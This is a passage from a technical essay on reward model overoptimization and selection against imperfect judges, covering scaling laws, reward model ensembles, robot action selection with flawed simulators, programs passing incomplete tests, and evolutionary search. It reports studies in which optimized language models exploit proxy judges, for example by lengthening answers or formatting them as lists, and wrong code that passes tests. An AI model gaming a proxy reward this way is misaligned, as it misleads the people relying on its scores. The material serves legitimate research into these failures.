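Reinforcement learning uses the same judge in another way. It adjusts the language model's own weights in many small steps, so that the model's answers get higher proxy scores. Here Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It cannot be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. The researchers tried versions without this flaw, but those extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

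Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise in gold score and the same later fall. Best-of-n stays close to the original language model, and its divergence grows only as ln n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the result of the last one, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence comes from changes, such as different phrasing, that don't affect either reward model's score. Conversely, a small, targeted change to the model can alter its behaviour a great deal.

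For this reason Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula for the divergence of best-of-n is an upper bound, so the true difference from reinforcement learning is at least as large as it appears in the plots.

When the researchers plotted gold scores directly against proxy scores, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n at first to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score.

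A common safeguard in reinforcement learning is to reduce the reward by a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. In these experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. Training settled at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without the penalty. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Replacing the judge during the search might help more. Suppose the team trains a new proxy k times, after equal distances d/k, and that α and β stay the same for each new proxy. Adding up the k pieces gives

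$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

so the extra gold score is βd·ln k. This is a calculation from the fitted law and not an experimental result, and it assumes that the distances simply add up.

Similar curves appear even when there is no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge whether each summary beat a reference summary. As the models moved further from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established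 than the exact formula.

In these experiments, the smallest model overoptimized most. This need not contradict the finding that the size of the language model hardly matters, because each model here judges its own answers, so a larger model is also a larger judge.

### What the decline implies about judge error

If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold score rises linearly with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues show that this relationship holds approximately when the error is not normal but stays within narrow bounds. In the experiments, however, the gold score fell while the proxy score was still rising, so independent normal error alone cannot explain the results.

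The remaining possibilities are that the error has another distribution or that it depends on the answer. Heavy-tailed independent error can also produce a peak and a decline, as shown earlier. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the Alignment Forum, finds the same difference between light and heavy tails in reinforcement learning.

However, error that is independent of an answer's quality can do only limited harm, whatever the shape of its distribution. A better answer is still at least as likely to win as a worse one, so the winner of best-of-n is, on average, no worse than a random draw. A gold score reliably below that of unselected answers would show that the error depends on the answer, and the fitted law does go below zero at large d.

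Gao and colleagues think dependence is the main cause. If the longer answer is better in every pair used to train a proxy, the proxy learns to reward length. Selection then picks answers longer than any in the training data, where extra length no longer helps. In their interpretation, independent noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score from the start, while failures on unfamiliar answers explain the β term and the decline. If so, β falls steadily with proxy size because larger judges score unfamiliar answers more accurately. The experiments do not separate the two effects, so this remains an interpretation.

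The set-up also leaves out the error that arises in real use when people label the data, because their choices may not reflect what they want. Comparing two reward models can't measure this error. The proxy and gold models also share an architecture, so their mistakes may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person.

### How much the training data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of pairwise comparisons used to train the proxy, and let K be the KL budget, which is the largest divergence from the original language model that the search may use. They argue that the achievable gain in gold score grows like

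$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

The law comes from a simplified model. Every possible answer has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The searcher knows nothing about the gold scores except the outcomes of M comparisons. Under these assumptions the gain Δ over an unselected answer satisfies

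$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from K holds because raising a normal distribution's mean by Δ requires a K of at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats. Best-of-1,000 with a perfect judge comes close to this limit. Its K is 5.9 nats, which allows a gain of at most 3.44 standard deviations, and its expected gain is 3.24.

The limit from M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, and the searcher has no reason to prefer any other answer to the average. At most about 2pM of these answers are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew their exact gold scores could do no better than pick the highest, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most √(2 ln m) standard deviations. With p = 1 and M = 300,000, the ceiling is 5.16 standard deviations, and doubling M raises it to only 5.29.

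Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes near the ceiling. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers once, which gives a complete ranking. Picking the highest-ranked relevant answer then achieves a gain of about σ√(2 ln(p√(2M))) if the KL budget is large enough. For large M, this is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. Together, the two results suggest that the largest useful n in best-of-n grows at a rate between √M and M.

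Under this law, the bound levels off once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM) and does not fall as the budget grows further. Extra selection does no harm in the constructed case because the proxy there is the average gold score given all the data. Such a proxy is already shrunk by the right amount, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. The paper's warning that too large a budget risks overoptimization rests on earlier experiments with trained reward models, whose scores don't have this guarantee.

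The researchers used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion in their own experiments. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested each on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy at any n up to 8,192.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, which was not statistically significantly different from the √(ln M) result. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, ln M fit slightly better than √(ln M) (95.4% against 95.1%). The two are hard to tell apart over this range because √(ln M) is almost a straight line in ln M. The √(ln M) line fit significantly better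 only with the two larger proxies and noiseless labels.

These fits support the finding that peak gold scores grow very slowly with more data. They do not test the plateau, because the researchers kept only the highest point of each curve and left K out of the fits.

### Ensembles of reward models

Running one trained reward model again on the same answer gives the same score, so repeated scoring cannot reduce its error. Several separately trained reward models can, to the extent that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. They compared three ways to combine the five scores:

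- the mean of the five
- the lowest of the five, which they call worst-case optimization
- the mean minus λ times the variance between the five, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization

Suppose the five proxies score answer A at 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and all score answer B at 0.9. A has the higher mean, 1.0, because of one proxy that is probably wrong. A's lowest score is 0.4, and its uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is about 0.5. Both are below 0.9, so both cautious rules choose B.

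Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n with n up to 12,500, or 8.4 nats. In some experiments they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training pairs, because human raters disagree on about that share of pairs. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles ended with gold scores about 30% higher than a single proxy when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Neither cautious rule showed overoptimization in this range, though gold scores could still decline at larger n. The plain mean did overoptimize with noisy labels.

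Ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. On its own, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent overoptimization, and at that size it noticeably lowered the final gold score. Increasing the number of proxies from three to four clearly improved results, but adding a fifth helped little.

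An ensemble cannot remove errors that all its members share. If k judges each have error variance σ_e² and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the mean of their scores has error variance

$$\sigma_e^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the error variance by 40%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 50%.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of the error is shared between reward models. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times into a reward model, giving 25 judges for each task and model size. The judges were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two judges built on different original models disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time, both for summaries and for a chat assistant. Judges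 built on the same original model overrated one another's choices, so an ensemble of them is less diverse than it looks. All five members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles were built on the same original model.

Ensembles worked better when their judges were built from different original models. On the summarization task with the largest judges, best-of-n winners beat unselected summaries 85.3% of the time with a single judge, 87.3% with an ensemble built from one original model, and 90% with an ensemble built from different ones, as scored by a larger reward model. These best-of-n experiments stopped at n = 64, so they provide little evidence about extreme selection.

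Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly and exposed errors that even the diverse ensembles shared, five of which Eisenstein and colleagues identified. The chat assistant came to format about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the training data. When judges rewarded general quality, summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When judges rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case every member of the ensemble favoured the change, so a penalty for disagreement would not have helped.

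Training several language models from scratch is also expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists cheaper designs, such as several output layers on one shared network, small trainable add-ons to a shared network, or a single reward model whose weights are the average of several models' weights. In the first two, the judges share most of their weights, which lowers the cost but probably also makes their errors more alike.

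## Robot actions and code selected by imperfect checkers

Nobody knows in advance which answers a trained reward model will overrate. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge whose errors the researchers chose. The judge is a physics simulator that predicts what a robot arm's next movements will do. The robot is simulated too, so the same simulator without the added errors gives a gold score for any action.

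π0.5, a vision-language-action model, controls the arm by turning camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. At each decision the model samples n short action sequences, and the judge simulates five control steps of each. The judge gives each sequence a task score for progress, such as moving the gripper closer to an apple, and a safety score that drops below zero if the arm would break a rule, for example by touching a simulated human hand. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest average of the two scores, and then the model samples again. An attempt at a task lasts up to 200 control steps, so it can take 40 rounds of best-of-n.

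The researchers tested three flawed judges:

- One adds random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, to each coordinate of the predicted object positions.
- One simulates an arm that responds too weakly to commands.
- One simulates an arm that responds too strongly.

The position noise is fresh noise, while the wrong dynamics are a systematic error.

### Results over all 60 tasks

The team ran each of 60 tasks from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark of household manipulation tasks with safety rules, ten times. An episode counts as a safe completion if the robot finishes the whole task without breaking a rule. Going from n = 1 to n = 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the flawed judges, and to 49.8% with a perfect judge.

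| Judge | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (n = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect, n = 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Position noise, n = 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak, n = 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong, n = 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, selecting with a flawed judge did no harm and may have helped a little, with a gain of 3.2 points and a standard error of up to 2.3 points. The two judges with wrong dynamics kept most of the perfect judge's gain in safe completion but much less of its reduction in violations.

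Position noise made the judge's scores almost useless for selection because a 10 cm error is large on the judge's scale. The task score gives full credit for approaching an object once the gripper gets 8 cm closer, and full credit for lifting it at 5 cm. The candidates' scores at a single decision had a standard deviation of about 0.110 under position noise, compared with about 0.024 under wrong dynamics. If the real differences between candidates are similar in all three conditions, they account for only about 5% of the variance under position noise. The selected actions averaged 0.190 on the proxy score and 0.020 on the gold score.

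### Tasks where more candidates did harm

Khattar and colleagues also report cases where a larger n made the robot perform worse. They chose these cases after seeing the results, to illustrate the effect, and some overlap.

In the hardest group of tasks involving human safety, when the judge simulated too strong an arm, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a task where the robot hands over a soda can, position noise cut safe completion from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75. In a banana-placing task where the judge simulated too weak an arm, the robot finished every episode, but violations rose from 40% at n = 5 to 80% at n = 50.

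In the soda result, successes fell from 5 in 10 episodes to 1 in 10. If n made no difference, a drop at least this large would happen about 7% of the time, given six successes across the 20 episodes. With 60 tasks and three kinds of error, there were 180 combinations to look through, so a few such drops could easily be luck.

The human-safety result is firmer. With 18 repetitions per task, which seem to include the original ten, safe completion still fell from 77% to 64%, while it stayed above 80% with the perfect judge. But the average proxy score in this group also fell, so the result doesn't fit the simple pattern of the proxy score rising while the gold score falls. Adding candidates cannot lower the expected highest score at any one decision, so the average must have fallen because the robot got into situations with worse options, perhaps through its own earlier choices.

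The frying-pan placement task with position noise comes closer to the textbook pattern. From n = 5 to n = 75, the average proxy score of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their average gold score went from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never finished the task with the noisy judge at any n, but it reached 100% success with the perfect judge.

### Missed unsafe choices

A robot that selects actions by a weighted score can choose an unsafe one for two reasons. The judge may predict the violation but score the action's progress highly enough to outweigh the penalty, which can happen even with a perfect judge. The other reason is judge error, where the judge predicts no violation when there is one. Khattar and colleagues call this a missed unsafe choice.

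To count missed unsafe choices, they took the 40 tasks at the two easier levels and saved all 75 candidates at each decision under position noise. They then chose again from the first 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75 candidates with a stricter rule, which discards every candidate with a predicted violation and picks the one with the highest task score from the rest. Any unsafe action chosen this way is one the judge missed. The number of decisions with such an action rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75, or roughly 1% of all decisions.

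A robot's gripper can reach its target sooner by taking a shortcut past someone's hand than by taking a detour. If noise makes the checker miss a collision with the hand, the shortcut looks both safe and fast. A larger pool of candidate actions is more likely to contain a shortcut misjudged in this way.

Part of the rise could come from which decisions were counted. The researchers left out decisions where the judge predicted a violation for every candidate. There were 268 of these at n = 5 and none at n = 75, so the larger count includes some dangerous situations that the smaller one leaves out. The judges with wrong dynamics don't have this problem, because for them the researchers counted the actions the robot actually took. Their missed unsafe choices still rose with n, from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one.

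A filter based on the judge's predicted violations cannot remove any of these actions, because the judge predicted "no violation" for each of them. The stricter rule would have made the same choices, because when the weighted score picks an action with no predicted violation, that action has the highest task score among the candidates predicted to be safe.

Khattar and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that no rule based on the judge's own predictions can filter such actions out. A rule requiring a few extra centimetres of predicted clearance could reject some of them, though it would also reject some safe actions.

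### Softer selection and new weights

Soft best-of-n, one of two remedies tested at n = 75, picks at random but favours high scores. It helped against wrong dynamics. With the weak arm, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. With the strong arm, a different setting raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. Against position noise the gain was only 1.3 points, and very soft selection lost most of the benefit with the weak and strong arms.

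These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the team tried four settings and reported the best ones on the same episodes, which is itself a small best-of-4. Both improved results also exceed the perfect judge's 49.8%. That could be luck, or it could be because the "perfect" judge is perfect only at predicting a score over the next five steps, and following that score greedily need not be the best way to finish a task.

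The other remedy was to reweight the task and safety scores so that the less reliable one counted for less. The researchers used gold scores of saved candidates to fit one pair of weights for each kind of error, then compared soft best-of-n with the original and the fitted weights. In the human-safety group, which had got worse at large n, safe completion with the fitted weights rose from 80% at n = 30 to 86% at n = 75, and violations fell from 6% to 4%.

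Over all the tasks in the comparison, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Safe completion, original → fitted weights | Violations, original → fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Arm too weak | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Arm too strong | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

For position noise, the fitted safety weight was zero, and the robot broke more rules as a result. The predicted violations were apparently so unreliable that ignoring them improved average scores. The fit also used the same 60 tasks as the test. For wrong dynamics, the weights came from only three tasks, which may be why they transferred so badly with the weak arm.

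A selector can do worse than these flawed simulators. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) tested best-of-n with Cosmos Policy, another robot model, and found that the selector available in real use did worse than choosing a candidate at random. Error independent of quality cannot cause this, so the selector must have favoured worse actions. The paper also reports a silent rendering fault that grew with the amount of compute, which could distort any comparison between small and large n.

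### Programs that pass incomplete tests

When the judge is a set of software tests, a program either passes or fails. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when a language model writes programs until one passes. The paper came out in November 2024 as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, and a revised version appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

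The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. The judge was the few unit tests that come with each exercise, which check the program's output for particular inputs. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests for the same exercises. Stroebl and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests in the extended version, and as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed at least one of the added ones. They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

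One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. An incorrect program by CodeGen-6B rounded every number down to an integer, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another exercise asks for number words in sorted order, and a program by Code Llama 7B dropped repeated words. Both are ordinary bugs that the tests happen not to cover, so the programs could pass without any attempt to exploit the judge.

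All programs that pass have the same score, so the judge cannot choose between them. Suppose a model solves an exercise with probability π, every correct program passes, and a wrong program passes with probability F. Then the chance that a passing program is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + F(1-\pi)}$$

Drawing more programs makes it more likely that one passes, but does not change the probability that a passing program is correct. If π = 20% of programs are correct and F = 5% of incorrect programs pass, that probability is at most 83%. A model with these rates can't match a stronger model that solves the exercise 90% of the time in one attempt, even by drawing a billion programs.

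Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests, and that this share fell nearly linearly as model accuracy rose. For many of the weaker models, the highest accuracy that repeated sampling could reach was below GPT-4o's accuracy in a single attempt. Exercises with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

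### When a wrong program is worse than none

The ceiling alone gives no reason to stop early. If a wrong program is no worse than no program, extra draws can only help. But a hidden bug in working software can do more harm than an unfinished task, so Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to each correct program, 0 to no program, and a penalty to each false positive. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on draws was 5 or fewer for all four models they show, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. This assumes that computing is free.

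Limiting the number of draws helps because exercises differ in difficulty. A draw or two usually produces a correct program for an easy exercise, so an exercise that is still unsolved is probably hard, and most programs that pass on hard exercises are wrong.

The paper includes a simple model of this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy exercises make up 58% of the total, and the language model solves them 87% of the time. It solves the remaining hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through the model gives these results:

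| Most draws allowed | Correct program | False positive | No program | Net value if a false positive costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 0.449 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 0.472 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 0.461 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 0.434 |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 0.432 |

Compared with a single draw, unlimited draws raise the share of correct programs by about 16 percentage points and the share of false positives by 17. From the third draw on, a false positive is more likely than a correct program. If the penalty for a false positive exceeds about 5, even the first draw has negative expected value, so the best policy is not to use the model.

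The share of false positives rose steeply with the number of draws for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so the best limit on draws at low costs was much higher for the latter. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the rates differed. Their gold score is also imperfect. For example, some exercises do not define what a program should do with an empty list, but the extended tests accept only one way of handling it.

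### Replications and counter-evidence

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports a replication with 17 models on HumanEval+, but it measured the share of wrong programs that pass (F in the formula above). F rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with model accuracy was 0.97. Wrong programs from stronger models pass more often, presumably because they are nearly right.

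This is compatible with what Stroebl and colleagues found, though it sounds like the opposite. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of exercises and the strong one 90%, and each writes 1,000 programs. The weak model writes 900 wrong programs, and about 14 of them pass along with its 100 correct ones, so 12% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model writes only 100 wrong programs, and 31 of them pass along with its 900 correct ones, so 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

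The same paper also tried checking each answer nine times instead of once. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, this lowered the ceiling for 61% of tasks but left the average ceiling unchanged. Averaging can lower the ceiling when a judge accepts a particular wrong answer more often than not, because it removes the noise that sometimes led the judge to reject that answer. In another setting, nine checks raised the ceiling for 86% of tasks, and the average rose from 0.569 to 0.638.

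Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, report better results for resampling on the same benchmarks. They compared eight attempts by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with one attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. When several programs passed the visible tests, they kept the one to which the smaller model had assigned the highest average log-probability per token.

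| Benchmark | 7B model, 8 attempts | 32B model, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The smaller model also took less time and energy on the study's GPUs. Its result is consistent with the ceiling argument, which rules out a match only when the stronger model's accuracy is above the weaker one's ceiling. Here the models were close enough for a few attempts to make up the difference. The study also gave no credit for returning nothing, so it penalized a false positive no more than a failure.

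These results still reflect the judge's mistakes. In a separate test, a heavily compressed 27-billion-parameter model wrote at least one correct program within 50 attempts for 72.3% of BigCodeBench tasks, but the selected program was correct for only 63.4%.

Stroebl and colleagues left open what happens when a language model writes both the code and the tests. Galanti and colleagues found that model-written tests help, but less than human-written ones. With 50 attempts on BigCodeBench, a compressed 7B model reached 53.5% with its own tests and 67.9% with the benchmark's visible tests. Many correct and incorrect programs gave identical results on the generated tests, so no selection rule based on those results could distinguish them.

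*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a team cannot predict its final accuracy by extrapolating from a few samples. The paper extends the formula for passing programs to judges that give graded scores. With such a judge, accuracy at large n depends on how much more often correct answers than wrong ones get the very highest scores. Accuracy at small n depends mostly on how well the judge weeds out the worst answers, and a judge can do this well but still be poor at telling correct from wrong among the highest-scoring answers. Without further assumptions, the same accuracy at small n is compatible with a final accuracy of 0% or 100%. On one school mathematics problem, the paper compares judges that gave nearly the same accuracy with few samples but clearly different accuracy with many.

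## How judge error builds up over generations

None of the winners in these experiments were used to make new candidates. Evolutionary search with an archive makes new candidates by editing earlier winners, so it matters how much of a winner's lead its children keep.

Animal breeders have the same problem. A farmer who breeds only from the cows that gave the most milk gets daughters that give more than the herd average but less than their mothers. Some of the mothers had better grazing that year, and daughters do not inherit grazing. The breeder's equation, which Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, credits to work by Lush in 1943, predicts how much of the lead survives:

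$$R = h^2 S$$

The selection differential, S, is how much the selected parents' average exceeds the whole herd's. The response, R, is how much their children's average exceeds that same herd average. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variance that parents pass on. If the chosen cows give 5 litres a day more than the herd average and h² is 0.3, their daughters will give 1.5 litres a day more than that average.

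### The breeder's equation with a judge

For a judge, a candidate's score has three parts. It is the sum of true quality q, inherited error b and fresh noise ε:

$$s = q + b + \varepsilon, \qquad \sigma_s^2 = \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

The second equation holds if the three parts are independent. Selection with intensity i raises the parents' mean score by iσ_s. If all three parts are also normally distributed, each contributes to that rise in proportion to its variance, by the same regression argument as for a single round of best-of-n. The children then start from their parents' quality and inherited error, but the judge draws new noise when it scores them. The gains that last from one generation to the next are therefore

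$$\Delta q = i\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_s}, \qquad \Delta b = i\,\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_s}$$

Fresh noise appears only in the denominator, where it makes both gains smaller.

Suppose quality and inherited error each have variance 1, fresh noise has variance 2, and the highest-scoring of 100 candidates becomes the only parent. On average, the winner scores 5.0 above the mean, with 1.25 from quality, 1.25 from inherited error and 2.5 from noise. Its children inherit the quality and the error but not the noise. After ten generations, the lineage has gained 12.5 in quality and 12.5 in inherited error, while noise still adds only 2.5 to the latest winner's score.

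The heritability of the score in this example is ½, because quality and inherited error together make up half of the variance. A team with an imperfect judge cannot tell from heritability alone whether the search is going well, because a judge with a large bias and no fresh noise also gives highly heritable scores. As long as the variances stay the same, the real share of the lasting gain is σ_q²/(σ_q² + σ_b²), regardless of how many generations the search runs.

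### One round of 1,000 against ten rounds of 100

The best of 1,000 independent candidates has an expected score 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. In the simplest archive with the same budget, 100 children compete in each of ten generations and only the winner becomes a parent. Each winner's expected score is 2.51 standard deviations above its siblings' mean, so if there is no fresh noise the total after ten generations is

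$$10 \times 2.51\,\tau = 25.1\,\tau$$

where τ is the standard deviation among the children of one parent.

The comparison depends on τ, how much children vary from their parent. Children made by a small edit usually vary less than programs written independently. If they vary 0.3 times as much, the archive reaches 7.5 standard deviations of the independent candidates' scores, more than twice the 3.24 that best-of-1,000 reaches. The two methods reach the same score when children vary about 0.13 times as much (3.24 divided by 25.1). If the first hundred children vary as much as independent candidates and only later generations vary less, that ratio falls to about 0.03.

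These gains in judge score may or may not be real. For the schedulers, independent candidates averaged 2.0% recovery in the simulator, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and half the variance was error. The table below sets the children's variation to 0.3 and compares a simulator whose error is all inherited with one whose error is all fresh noise. Smaller edits don't reduce the noise, because it comes from the simulator.

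| Simulator's error | Search | Winner's expected score | Expected real recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inherited | Best-of-1,000 | 3.62% | 2.81% |
| All inherited | Ten generations of 100 | 5.76% | 3.88% |
| All fresh | Best-of-1,000 | 3.62% | 2.81% |
| All fresh | Ten generations of 100 | 3.61% | 2.76% |

With inherited error, the archive finds a better scheduler, but the overestimate of its quality is also larger, at 1.88 points against 0.81. The archive is the better choice here for a team that wants the best program, though it leaves a larger error to correct if the team needs to know how good that program is.

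With fresh noise, the archive loses its advantage. Noise now has eleven times the variance of the real differences between siblings, so the judge often picks the wrong sibling. The break-even value rises from 0.13 to about 0.31.

### When the variation runs out

The ten-generation total depends on three assumptions that may not hold: children's scores follow a normal distribution, each generation adds as much new variation as the last, and edits neither improve nor damage a program on average.

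Selection itself distorts the distribution of inherited values. Houchmandzadeh shows that the breeder's equation holds for every selection rule only if inherited values and noise have particular matching distributions, of which the normal is the standard case. When he simulated a million individuals whose inherited values had two peaks and bred from those above a threshold, the fraction of the parents' lead that passed to the children depended on the threshold. He also warns against treating h² as constant over many generations, because the inherited variance changes as selection proceeds.

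In a program search, the easy improvements usually come first. If each generation's children vary 20% less than the previous generation's, the archive with τ = 0.3 reaches 3.4 standard deviations after ten generations, hardly more than best-of-1,000, instead of 7.5. It could never pass 3.8, however long it ran.

The problem is worse if variation in quality runs out before variation in inherited error does. Suppose the two start with equal variance, and the standard deviation of quality falls by 20% per generation while that of inherited error stays the same. Half of the lasting gain in score is real in the first generation, but less than 2% is real by the tenth. The score is still rising at a good pace by then, and true quality has not fallen, but nearly all of the rise is error.

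Judge error can also stop growing. The teacher who gives long essays a five-point bonus soon receives only long essays. They all get the same bonus, so selection cannot increase it, and this kind of flaw inflates a score by at most five points.

### Selection of the luckiest

Keeping a single parent gives the largest gain in the next generation but may not in the long run, because it discards every other promising candidate based on one noisy score. *K-Branching Random Walk with Noisy Selection* (Desmarais, Schertzer and Talyigás, 2025) analyses this trade-off in a population model.

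The model has a population of K members, each with a true fitness. Each member has the same number of children, for a total of N, and a child's fitness is its parent's plus a random step. K of the N children survive, drawn without replacement, with weight exp(βy) for a child of fitness y, as in soft best-of-n.

Selection is noisy when β is small and becomes accurate as β grows. The draw is equivalent to adding an independent random number to each child's fitness and keeping the K highest totals, so it also describes a judge that makes an independent random error in scoring each child. In the version with an explicit threshold, the chance that a child beats its parent by more than x falls like exp(−x), while the chance that the random number adds more than x falls like exp(−βx). When β is below 1, large random additions are therefore more common than large improvements.

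The researchers write K as N^γ, so a smaller γ means stricter selection. For very large N, progress is fastest at

$$\gamma_c = \frac{k\,\bigl(2-(k+1)\beta\bigr)}{(k+1)\,(2-k\beta)}$$

where k is the largest whole number below 1/β. For β = 0.6, k is 1 and the threshold is 0.8/2.8 ≈ 0.29. Below the threshold, progress per generation is 2.5γ in units of ln N, and above it progress is 1 − γ. Applied to a million children, the formulas give:

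| Survivors out of 1,000,000 | γ | Progress per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 52 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 63,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Progress is about a third as fast with 4 survivors as with 52. Desmarais and colleagues call the range below the threshold "selection of the luckiest" and prove that the fittest children do not survive there.

This happens because there are so many ordinary children. Among one parent's children, the number at height x above the parent falls like exp(−x), and each has weight exp(0.6x), so their combined weight falls like exp(−0.4x). An outstanding child has a better chance of selection than any single sibling, but its ordinary siblings have more weight in total. It still gets a place if there are many, but if there are only a few, most go to ordinary children by luck.

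When selection is noisier, more candidates should survive. At β = 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.55, or about 1,900 of the million. At β = 1 or above, the threshold is zero, and stricter selection always speeds up progress.

*Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2025) studies a version closer to an archive with a judge. Each individual has an inherited value and a visible score equal to that value plus new noise, and the K individuals with the highest scores become parents. The threshold formula is the same when steps and noise both have exponential tails. In simulations with 100,000 individuals, progress again peaked at an intermediate strictness, including when the noise was normally distributed.

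The simulation results approach the formulas very slowly as N grows, so the table shows the general pattern rather than settings to copy. Both papers are purely theoretical, though Talyigás and colleagues suggest testing the idea on bacteria that must swim through a tube before they are allowed to reproduce.

A rough calculation shows the same trade-off in an archive of ordinary size. It assumes scores are normally distributed in every generation and subtracts the variation that selection removes. The search again runs for ten generations of 100 children with τ = 0.3, but now keeps ten parents until the final winner is picked. Without fresh noise, the total gain falls from 7.5 to about 5.8 standard deviations. With as much fresh noise as in the table of schedulers, the real gain rises from 0.76 percentage points to about 1.5. A good program whose first score was too low by chance may now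 survive, and the judge tests its code again each time it scores a descendant.

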